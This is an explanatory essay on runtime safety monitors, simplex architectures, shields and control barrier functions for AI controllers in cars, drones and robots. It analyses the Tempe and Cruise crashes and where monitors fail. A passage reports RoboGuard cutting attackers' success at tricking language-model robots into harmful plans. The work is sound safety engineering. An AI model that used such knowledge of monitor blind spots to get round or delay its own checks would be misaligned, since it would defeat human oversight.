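# Limits of runtime safety monitors when AI provides a system's core function

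## What a runtime safety monitor does, and what changes when the AI does the main job

A runtime safety monitor, which engineers also call a guard, checks a system's state or proposed actions during operation and can block or replace an action. Automatic emergency braking in a car is an everyday example. A person drives, and the system applies the brakes only when a collision seems imminent.

Runtime safety monitors predate the current interest in AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with one on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system, fitted less than two years earlier, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft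 up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The monitor overrode a human in this case, but the design doesn't require one, and engineers now use the same kind of monitor to override software.

When that software is an AI, much depends on whether it performs the system's core function, which is the job the system exists to do, or a protective or supporting function. A taxi's core function is to drive people places, while its seat belts serve a protective function. The AI component that chooses the system's actions is called the AI controller.

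### One control cycle

Suppose a self-driving car is in a town, with a stopped van 20 metres ahead. The car's software repeats the same steps in short rounds, many each second.

The round begins with sensor readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software uses these readings to build a local model, the system's current picture of its surroundings. A human driver's local model might include a van stopped ahead, a cyclist on the left and a light turning amber. The term "local model" comes from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which pairs it with a domain model. The domain model describes how things in the system's surroundings move and interact, and the system uses it to forecast what happens next. Human drivers similarly know that cyclists wobble and that wet roads lengthen braking. In a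 self-driving car, the domain model covers things such as momentum, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers may write it by hand or produce it with machine learning.

Working from both models, the AI controller proposes an action. Suppose it proposes to hold the present speed of 13 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour, for another half second. (Real rounds are shorter; half a second keeps the arithmetic visible.)

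Before the car carries this out, the monitor checks it. When the monitor intervenes, it switches to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or action. Here the fallback is full braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which comes to 13 metres. Half a second of steady driving would leave the van 13.5 metres ahead, so the car could still stop afterwards, and the monitor lets the action through unchanged. In the next round the AI controller proposes the same action, which would now leave only 7 metres. The monitor rejects it and brakes at once, and the car stops half a metre short of the van.

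In both rounds, the monitor checked whether the fallback would still work after the action. The car was not about to touch the van within the half second in either round. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not broken any rule yet, but no controller can stop it from crashing. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The safety envelope, the set of states or actions within which the monitor lets the AI controller act freely, has to lie inside that region. More formally, the monitor takes the state *x* and the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub> and returns an actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>, which should be as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as safety permits. Some monitors therefore adjust an action slightly, while others replace it entirely.

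A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against an action that would have been safe. For example, if the next lane is empty and the AI controller proposes to steer round the van, a monitor that computes only stopping distances brakes anyway. A missed hazard is a dangerous action or state that the monitor lets through. If ice limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 28 metres. With the van 20 metres away, a monitor that still uses the dry-road braking rate allows the controller to hold speed.

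The ice example involved an error in the domain model. The local model can also be wrong. If the perception software never detected the van, no calculation will include it. If the monitor reads the same local model as the AI controller, an error in that model will make both go wrong at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket fail this way when the power goes out.

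A more cautious monitor misses less unsafe behaviour but has lower permissiveness, meaning that it allows a smaller share of safe behaviour. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the choice of threshold as an explicit trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of human reviewers. Too much caution can also make the system less safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the safety consultancy Adelard, list both overzealous and insensitive guards among the things that can make the wider system behave unsafely.

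Timing matters as much as accuracy. In the example, a monitor that reacts one round late reacts 7 metres from the van, when braking no longer helps. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers specify the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the required response and the deadline for that response for every condition a monitor watches.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish checks on the environment (such as whether the weather is within what the system can handle), on the internal health of the learned component, and on its behaviour. The fallback may be a brief course correction, slower operation, a halt or an abandoned mission. Refusing an action leaves the system in its current state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. A monitor can stop the arm from entering a restricted area, but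 the arm is still holding the mug, and putting it down requires a suitable surface and a clear path to that surface.

### Why engineers add monitors to AI

Assurance means justified confidence that dangerous failures will stay below a stated rate, which for some systems is very low. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure "catastrophic" if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts the acceptable probability of such a failure at about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and adds that no single failure may be enough to cause one.

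Bloomfield and Rushby explain why running a system and counting failures is not a practical way to establish a very low failure rate. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing therefore takes roughly a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

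Butler and Finelli reached this result at NASA long ago, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that meets this target fails on average once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Dividing that figure by the number of copies on test gives the expected wait for a single failure, which is about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical. Extrapolating from the bug record of one real program, they estimated that finding its 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. They found an exception for slow systems. If a program takes one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight control software, which takes ten inputs a second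 or more, or driving software, which is hardly slower.

Airliners nevertheless meet the standard because engineers specify what the software must do, examine how it does it, and build confidence that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can take *n* hours without failure as grounds for expecting about 10*n* more. They can also build up the claim in stages. A new aircraft type might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few aircraft are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing would cover that. The first year's service then supports the claim for the second.

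A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set by training. Engineers cannot inspect these weights and explain why the network will act correctly in every case, so they have no prior confidence for testing to multiply. Research has begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this some way short of what assurance needs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, are more hopeful about proofs for smaller networks. However, they report severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, directly to large models. Good benchmark scores do not provide the missing confidence either, because a model can score well while the system around it fails dangerously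 in untested conditions.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries through driving experience alone. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises their calculation that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about that death rate.

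At the time, fleets seemed decades away from driving that far. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars operate, which Quartz (2026) notes are all pre-mapped and urban, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of what RAND calculated is needed to show that driverless cars match human drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want them to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that. Using past mileage to predict safety also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, which engineers have to justify again whenever the software or the surroundings change.

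Engineers who cannot show that an AI controller will act safely in all circumstances can use a monitor to check, during operation, that it is acting safely in the circumstances it meets. If the monitor and its fallback are simple, conventional software, engineers can verify them in the ordinary way. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof of safety gets no harder as the AI controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They caution that the proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, so it no longer holds if the real system differs greatly from the model. They also intend the monitor to add to confidence in the controller, so engineers must already have some confidence in the controller itself.

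### Improving a function and providing it

A monitor's usefulness also depends on what can run the system after it overrules the AI. Google's data centres are an easy case. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different cooling actions would affect energy use, and picks the most economical ones that satisfy its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the rules that conventional cooling systems follow take over. The AI saved around 30% of the energy on average, so switching it off uses more electricity but still keeps the servers cool. Because intervening did so little harm, the engineers could use a cautious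 monitor, and they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of settings even though this reduced the savings.

A driverless taxi has no such reserve. Waymo's "rider-only" miles are driven without a human driver, so on those miles the AI provides the core function and no older controller can take over to finish the trip. A monitor can stop the car but cannot drive it to its destination. A monitor that could do so would be a second AI driver, with the same need for assurance as the first. Every intervention interrupts the service, and a car stopped in traffic may itself be a hazard.

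The monitor also has worse information. A cooling monitor can get most of the data it needs from ordinary instruments, since temperatures are easy to measure. A driving monitor needs data on where pedestrians are and which way they are heading, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that conventional software can build only a crude picture of this. The monitor must either use that picture or rely on AI perception, which is part of what engineers wanted it to guard against.

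Engineers have responded in four ways. Some keep the monitor simple and verify it, often in a simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified fallback and a rule for switching between them. Some give the monitor better perception or require evidence from the AI. Others try to make the AI itself trustworthy. Still others limit the conditions in which the system may work, called its operating domain, to those whose hazards they know. The choice depends on how much useful behaviour is lost, whether a safe fallback exists, and whether the monitor detects the failures the AI makes.

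## The argument that a monitor can constrain only what it can predict

The argument starts from what a monitor must have before it can stop a harm in time:

1. The monitor needs a specification of the harm, precise enough for software to check.
2. It needs an observation that reveals the harm or its approach.
3. It needs a forecast that reaches far enough ahead to leave time for a response.
4. It needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks.
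5. When an AI performs the core function in an open environment, some serious harms will lack at least one of these.

If all five premises are true, a monitor cannot make such a system safe on its own. The first four are hard to dispute, since they only spell out what a timely intervention involves. People disagree about the fifth, and whether it is true varies from system to system. A monitor that keeps a server room below a set temperature probably has everything it needs, but a monitor for a household robot may not. *Physical AI* gives three ways a robot washing a cup could go wrong: it could crush the cup, reach for the place where the cup used to be, or mix cleaning agents that react dangerously. A force sensor can reveal excessive grip, and a timestamp can reveal that a position estimate is out of date. Neither would show that the robot was about to mix the wrong chemicals. Detecting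 that takes a rule about chemicals and knowledge of what is in the bottles.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's factory-fitted collision avoidance system was inactive because its designers had it switch off during self-driving tests. The remaining safeguards were the self-driving software's hazard-avoidance routine and a human operator, who was looking down towards a phone. The routine was not a separate monitor, but it had the same function, and the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that it fell short on all four requirements.

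The specification was incomplete, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The observations were also unstable. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle.

This ruined the forecast because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 29, with its automated braking capped at 7 metres per second squared. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car had roughly 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop, even if the brakes had reached their limit instantly.

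Hard braking could still have reduced the force of the collision, but Uber's engineers had ruled it out. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision. It began slowing the car gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when that can only reduce the force of a collision.

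### Removing one requirement at a time

Too much went wrong in the Tempe crash to tell whether one missing requirement would have been enough on its own, but laboratory experiments can isolate each requirement. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested monitors on a robot arm doing kitchen tasks. These monitors relied on a learned world model, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into a summary of the current state and predicts how that state will change.

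In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The monitor had a specification (the wax must not exceed 72°C) and a safe alternative (lifting the pan). The researchers varied what it could observe. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in every trial. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed 85% of the time, because wax that is about to overheat looks much like wax that is safe.

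Standard accuracy scores understated this gap. A simple classifier that used only the ordinary camera's images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, against 97% for infrared. But most of the test data was safe, so a classifier could score well while missing many unsafe cases. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, the ordinary camera's score fell to 63%, while infrared scored 98%.

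In the other task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. A camera can show a spill once it has happened, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake only once. The researchers recorded the forecasts without letting the monitor intervene, so the trials tested its warnings and not its ability to prevent spills.

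A monitor with good sensors and forecasts can still fail if its specification leaves out a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not flag a car that stops in front of a fire engine without hitting it. Engineers can add a rule once they know about the problem, and for a system with one function they can often work out the hazards in advance from the function and its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is much harder for a general-purpose system such as a large language model, because the analysis would have to cover every job people might give it.

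A fallback response can itself be unsafe, as a case from the same city shows. In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then misread the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. Staying still was the safe action here, although pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that an updated car would have remained stationary. The car chose the wrong response because it had misread the crash, so a fallback that depends on the situation needs good observations too.

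### Listing dangers or listing permissions

Engineers who have good sensors and a workable fallback must still decide what the monitor will enforce. They can list dangers and allow everything else, or list acceptable behaviour and block everything else.

A safety monitor can be very effective against the dangers its rules cover. *Physical AI* describes RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that take their plans from a language model. It applies general safety rules to the current scene, so that a rule against harming people becomes a ban on entering an area where someone is standing. In tests where attackers tried to trick the robot into harmful plans, RoboGuard cut their success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. Attackers who adapted their methods to RoboGuard succeeded only slightly more often, at rates of 2.5% to 5.2%. However, the protection depends on complete rules and an accurate description of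 the scene. If nobody thought of a hazard, or the scene description leaves out a person, the robot can carry out a harmful plan that passes every check.

A monitor that permits only listed behaviour protects against unforeseen dangers but also blocks unforeseen good solutions. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, observe that such a monitor will sometimes reject an output better than a conventional algorithm's. The AI can then be only as smart as the monitor allows. This is a serious drawback, because engineers often choose AI for solutions they could not have written down themselves.

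A monitor can make a system perform worse even when it never intervenes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose AI controller correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe and optimal, but also that it would probably trigger a very sensitive emergency braking system. The controller therefore has to choose a worse manoeuvre. Engineers want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, allows good behaviour even when it is unfamiliar, and responds to real danger, but these aims conflict.

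The dilemma is most severe when the rules describe actions. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes approaches a self-driving car from behind, and the AI controller proposes to mount an empty pavement. A monitor that permits only ordinary lane driving would block this. A monitor whose rule is to avoid hitting anything or anyone can allow it, even if no engineer imagined the situation. Rules about outcomes leave much more room for new solutions, but they also require the monitor to predict what each action will lead to. Whether it can do so depends on what "predict" means.

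### Two meanings of "predict"

The claim that a monitor can constrain only what it can predict might mean that the monitor has to forecast the AI's choices. It would then rule out most monitors, since a component that could foresee every choice of a highly capable AI would need to be about as capable itself. Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), seems to support the claim read this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites this law, by which safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as the system it controls.

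But a monitor can wait to see the action the AI proposes, so it does not have to predict it. A chess arbiter can tell whether a grandmaster's move is legal without being able to find or even understand it. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat the AI as a black box, assuming nothing about its inner workings, and think it could even keep learning during operation. Ashby's law is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the monitor needs only enough responses to prevent the harms in question, and one response may work against many different bad proposals. For example, full braking works the same way whether the AI controller misjudged a distance or misread a sign.

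Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed action, *F*(*x*, *u*) the set of all states that might follow, and *R* the recoverable region. The monitor allows *u* only if every state in *F*(*x*, *u*) lies inside *R*. If the system starts inside *R*, every allowed action keeps it there, and when the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over from a state in which it still works. The rule does not depend on how the AI picks *u*, so the system stays safe under any AI controller.

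Some harms build up over many steps. For example, an AI agent that sends emails could reveal a secret across ten messages, each harmless by itself. The monitor still does not need to predict the next message if the state *x* includes what the earlier ones revealed. But it must keep that record and assess what the messages reveal together, which may be difficult.

The claim is much more serious if "predict" means forecasting what a proposed action will do. The safety argument just given holds only if *x*, *F* and *R* are all correct. Observation errors make *x* wrong, as with the wax, and forecasting errors make *F* wrong, as with the rice. *R* combines the specification with the fallback, so it will be wrong if engineers have overlooked a harm or overestimated what the fallback can do.

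A monitor also cannot judge safety from the command alone, because the same command can have different physical effects in different states. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap. Hard braking is safe on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind, so the monitor needs data on the lorry as well as the command. Bloomfield and Rushby give an easier case, an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can give the monitor the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back, so the check involves no AI.

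When engineers are unsure what an action will do, they can make *F* larger to cover more of what might happen, but fewer actions then pass. Suppose a monitor is designed to allow for any pedestrian on the kerb stepping out 3 metres ahead of the car. At a braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared, the car can stop in that distance only from about 6 metres per second (14 miles per hour) or less, even if the brakes act instantly. It would have to drive that slowly along every busy street. Kim and colleagues faced the same trade-off with the rice. They adjusted the robot's caution to how well its model predicted failures, which made the robot safer but more conservative.

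The dilemma therefore also applies to rules about outcomes. These rules can permit actions that nobody listed, but only where the monitor can predict that the outcome will be acceptable.

### Guardrails and a drone

Many discussions of AI safety call such protections "guardrails". John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York consider the metaphor misleading in their white paper *AI Guardrails*. The university's December announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggests that the metaphor may be over-simplistic and that safety engineering offers more specific ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI. The requirements above show one weakness of the metaphor. Road engineers put a steel barrier where they already know there is a drop, so the barrier doesn't need to observe or predict anything. A monitor for a self-driving car has to locate hazards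 while the car is moving, including a pedestrian who has just changed direction.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish extrinsic controls, which act from outside the AI, from intrinsic controls, which are part of it. A runtime safety monitor is extrinsic, while training a model to refuse dangerous requests is intrinsic. They also set out a five-level hierarchy of controls. Safety engineers have long ranked controls, and the best-known ranking from workplace safety also has five levels. Its levels, from most to least preferred, are removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, engineered barriers, procedures, and protective equipment. By that workplace ranking, a monitor is an engineered barrier, so engineers should first ask whether they can remove the hazard, perhaps by routing a drone away from people.

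A drone is also the York paper's example of a system that suits extrinsic control. From outside, a monitor can use airspeed to check the drone's stall margin, which is the gap between its airspeed and the speed at which its wings stop producing enough lift. It can use position to check exclusion zones, where the drone must not fly. Neither check requires knowing why the AI chose a particular manoeuvre. The harms are easy to specify and to observe with ordinary instruments, and forecasting them relies on well-understood physics. The alternative actions are also fairly simple, such as lowering the nose to regain speed or turning away from a boundary.

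McDermid and colleagues therefore reject the argument's conclusion for this drone. They think certification can be based on the monitor, so the quality of the AI is a commercial matter. If the AI plans poor routes, the operator loses money or customers, but the monitor still keeps the drone from stalling or entering forbidden airspace.

Winther and Fredriksen make much the same argument about industrial plants and cars. Where a separate, verified safety function exists, a badly behaved AI will trigger it too often. They regard this as a reliability problem that usually needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem. Their preferred design also keeps the old control software, which can take over from the AI before the safety function has to act.

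They require stronger evidence where no separate safety function exists. Engineers must then show that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the old control software can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail. Whether this is possible depends largely on how fast the system changes state. A chemical process that heats up over an hour leaves far more time than a car in traffic. The design also assumes that older software can do the job, and a driverless taxi has no such software.

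The York conclusion seems right for a delivery drone if stalls and forbidden airspace are the only hazards that matter. But a drone could fly fast enough to avoid stalling, stay out of every exclusion zone and still hit a paraglider. If such collisions are a realistic risk, the monitor must also detect other aircraft, which makes its task more like that of a monitor in a self-driving car.

The conclusion is harder to defend if the mission is safety-critical. Suppose the drone carries a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped. The monitor can protect people on the ground by preventing a stall and keeping the drone out of forbidden airspace, and it can send the drone home, but none of this gets the defibrillator to the patient. If the AI picks a slow route or keeps proposing manoeuvres that the monitor rejects, the patient may die even though every check worked. Blocking actions cannot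 force a delivery, a limit that theorems on enforceable policies make precise. As with the driverless taxi, a fallback that could finish the job would need as much assurance as the AI. Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises the same difficulty, because a patient can die from a withheld drug as well as from an overdose.

The harm an aborted flight can do depends on what help the patient would get without the drone. If an ambulance sets out at the same time anyway, an aborted flight leaves the patient no worse off than before the service existed, and the AI's quality affects only how much the drone adds. This is close to the commercial case. But if the drones usually arrive first and the health service responds by cutting ambulance crews, patients come to depend on the AI. An aborted flight can then deprive someone of the help an ambulance would have brought, and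 a certificate that covers only the monitor no longer covers the main danger.

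## The view that a simple verified envelope can make an untrusted AI safe

Many machines are dangerous mainly because of what they might do, such as hit a wall or fly into a hillside. For these machines, a small amount of verified software might make even a very bad AI safe. But blocking bad actions is not enough when people depend on a machine to finish its job, as with the defibrillator drone.

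The argument for this view is that the monitor has to check only the AI's proposed actions, not the AI itself. If every action it permits leaves the system in the recoverable region, the system stays safe even when the AI is badly trained or controlled by an attacker.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that simple safety monitors are enough for self-driving cars, but they acknowledge an argument for them. Accidents happen in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A monitor might therefore need to recognise only when to brake or swerve, not how the danger arose.

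### The simplex architecture and its proof

Lui Sha and colleagues introduced the simplex architecture in 1994, when the untrusted component was usually ordinary software that nobody had managed to verify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026) that it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Sha summed up the idea in the title of his 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Zheng and colleagues now propose the same design for machines that use large AI models. They describe it as separating capability from authority. The AI may propose anything, but it controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

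The design defines a safe region, *S*, which contains every system state in which no harm has happened. The recoverable region, *R*, is the part of *S* from which the fallback can keep the system in *S* from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in *S* but no longer in *R*.

Under the switching rule already described, the monitor allows a proposed action *u* in state *x* only if every state that might follow, the set *F*(*x*, *u*), lies inside *R*. Otherwise the fallback acts.

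The safety proof uses induction. It shows that the system starts in *R*, and that if the system is in *R* in any one round, it will also be there in the next:

1. The system starts in *R*.
2. Suppose it is in *R* now and the monitor permits *u*. The next state is in *R*, because the monitor checked every state that might follow.
3. Suppose instead that the monitor blocks *u* and the fallback acts. The next state is again in *R*, because a fallback that can keep the system safe from now on can still do so one round later.
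4. The system is therefore in *R* in every round. Since *R* lies inside *S*, the system never leaves *S*.

The proof assumes nothing about how the AI controller picks *u*, but it does rest on six other assumptions.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The AI controller gets control only when the system is in *R*. |
| State | The monitor's reading of *x* is correct, or its error has a known limit that the check allows for. |
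| Model | *F*(*x*, *u*) includes everything that can follow, including what happens between checks. |
| Fallback | The fallback keeps the system in *S* from every state in *R*, and the brakes or motors obey it. |
| Specification | *S* leaves out every harm that matters. |
| Timing and isolation | The monitor finishes each check in time, and the AI controller cannot delay, bypass or alter it. |

A working design also needs a rule for giving control back to the AI. If the AI regains control when the system is barely inside *R*, it may push the system back to the edge, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Engineers usually have the fallback keep control until the system is well inside *R* or a minimum time has passed.

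Some monitors check only the current state, not the proposed action. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues used such a monitor for traffic lights in *RADICS*. They require that no single decision can cause total failure, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars. This condition makes sense for a monitor that reacts only after a bad decision has begun to take effect. The condition can be looser if the monitor checks each action in advance and can forecast its effects.

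Wheatman and colleagues' results show what the design can achieve when the condition holds. In a simulated grid of four junctions, an AI trained on heavy traffic moved cars about 10% faster than a simple timer. The researchers then cut the traffic on most of the incoming roads. This should have made the task easier, but the average speed under the AI fell to 3.4 metres per second, compared with 5.9 under the timer. Over the whole run, the AI averaged 5.53 and the timer 5.65. A system that used the AI but switched to the timer when speeds dropped, or when a short simulation predicted that they would, averaged 5.94. It outperformed both controllers partly because the timer can run the junctions for as long as necessary.

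### A car and a fixed obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, towards a fixed obstacle. When the monitor orders an emergency stop, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes act, and the car then slows by at least 5 metres per second squared. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres in all. More generally, with speed *v*, delay *τ* and guaranteed braking *a*, the car is in the recoverable region if its distance *d* from the obstacle satisfies

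*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*.

The monitor applies this test to the state that each proposed action would produce. Suppose it checks ten times a second and, for simplicity, that ordinary changes of speed take effect at once. The obstacle is 52.5 metres away, and the AI controller proposes to hold the car's speed. A tenth of a second later the car would have 50.5 metres left and would need 50, so the monitor allows this. If the AI instead proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared, the car would still have about 50.5 metres left but would need 50.9, so the monitor rejects the proposal and brakes.

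Once a stop begins, the state has to include how much of the delay has passed. A car that begins its stop at exactly 50 metres is 48 metres away after a tenth of a second. It has 0.4 seconds of delay left, so it needs 8 + 40 = 48 metres to stop and is still in the recoverable region. If the state left out the elapsed delay, the car would wrongly count as too close.

If engineers can guarantee a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road may be wet, braking from 20 metres per second takes about 67 metres and the whole stop about 77. A car 50 metres from the obstacle could previously travel at 20 metres per second, but the monitor must now hold it to about 16.

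Measurement errors shrink the envelope further. If the true speed may be 1 metre per second above the reading, the monitor must allow for a speed of 21 metres per second, from which the car needs 84 metres to stop. If the obstacle may also be 2 metres closer than measured, the monitor must intervene when the measured distance is 86 metres. On a dry road with accurate sensors, the car could safely have travelled another 36 metres before braking.

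Overestimating the available braking is worse than underestimating it. If the monitor is designed for braking of 5 m/s² and the road allows only 3 m/s², it triggers the stop 50 metres from the obstacle and the car hits it at about 28 miles per hour. The induction is still valid, but the model's braking assumption is false, so the proof does not establish that the car will stop in time.

### Correcting an action or limiting the choice

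A basic simplex monitor either accepts the AI's action or hands control to the fallback. Engineers can get a gentler response from a control barrier function, which assigns each state *x* a number *h*(*x*) that is zero or more inside the envelope and negative outside it. For the car, *h* can be the spare distance:

*h* = *d* − *vτ* − *v*²/2*a*.

The monitor then limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

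where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When there is plenty of spare distance, the car may use it up quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy this rule, the monitor picks the one closest to the AI's proposal *u*<sub>des</sub>, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖².

Here *u* is the car's acceleration. Distance falls at rate *v* and speed changes at rate *u*, so the rule becomes

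*u* ≤ (*γh* − *v*)/(*τ* + *v*/*a*).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on the dry road, with *γ* equal to 1 per second. At 80 metres from the obstacle, it has 30 metres to spare and may accelerate by up to 2.2 metres per second squared. At 70 metres, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 metres, it must brake by at least 2.2 metres per second squared. If the AI proposes to hold its speed at that distance, the monitor substitutes this minimum braking, but if the AI proposes braking by 3 metres per second squared, the monitor changes nothing. The simplex monitor would have let the car hold its speed until about 52 metres and then braked hard. With a larger *γ*, the monitor intervenes later, closer to the point where the simplex monitor would. If *γ* is 4 per second, it starts correcting a car that holds its speed at 55 metres instead of 70.

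*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of the smoother ride. Near the edge of the envelope, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. For machines with more complicated dynamics, the calculation may not finish in time. There may also be no action that satisfies the rule. At 50 metres, for example, the formula above requires braking of 4.4, and a car on the wet road cannot brake that hard. A valid *h* has to account for the machine's limits, and finding one for a complicated machine is still an open problem.

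A shield does more of its computation before the system runs. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and might otherwise have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. Engineers first divide the possible states into a finite grid. They remove every state in which the harm has happened, then every state in which all actions could lead to a removed state, and repeat this second step until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the shield lets the AI choose only among such actions.

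In the braking example, suppose the AI decides once a second whether to gain 5 metres per second, lose 5 or hold its speed. The car needs 30 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, 50 from 20, and 75 from 25. If the shield uses these distances as the boundary, it gives the following choices to a car travelling at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | accelerate, hold speed, brake |
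| 80 metres | hold speed, brake |
| 60 metres | brake |

Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as staying still after a red signal until it turns green. Their main limitation is the number of states they must cover. With 100 possible distances and 100 possible speeds, the grid has 10,000 states, and adding one other car with its own distance and speed raises this to 100 million. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and each square of a coarser grid must count as dangerous if any state inside it is dangerous.

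### Neural networks under a simplex monitor

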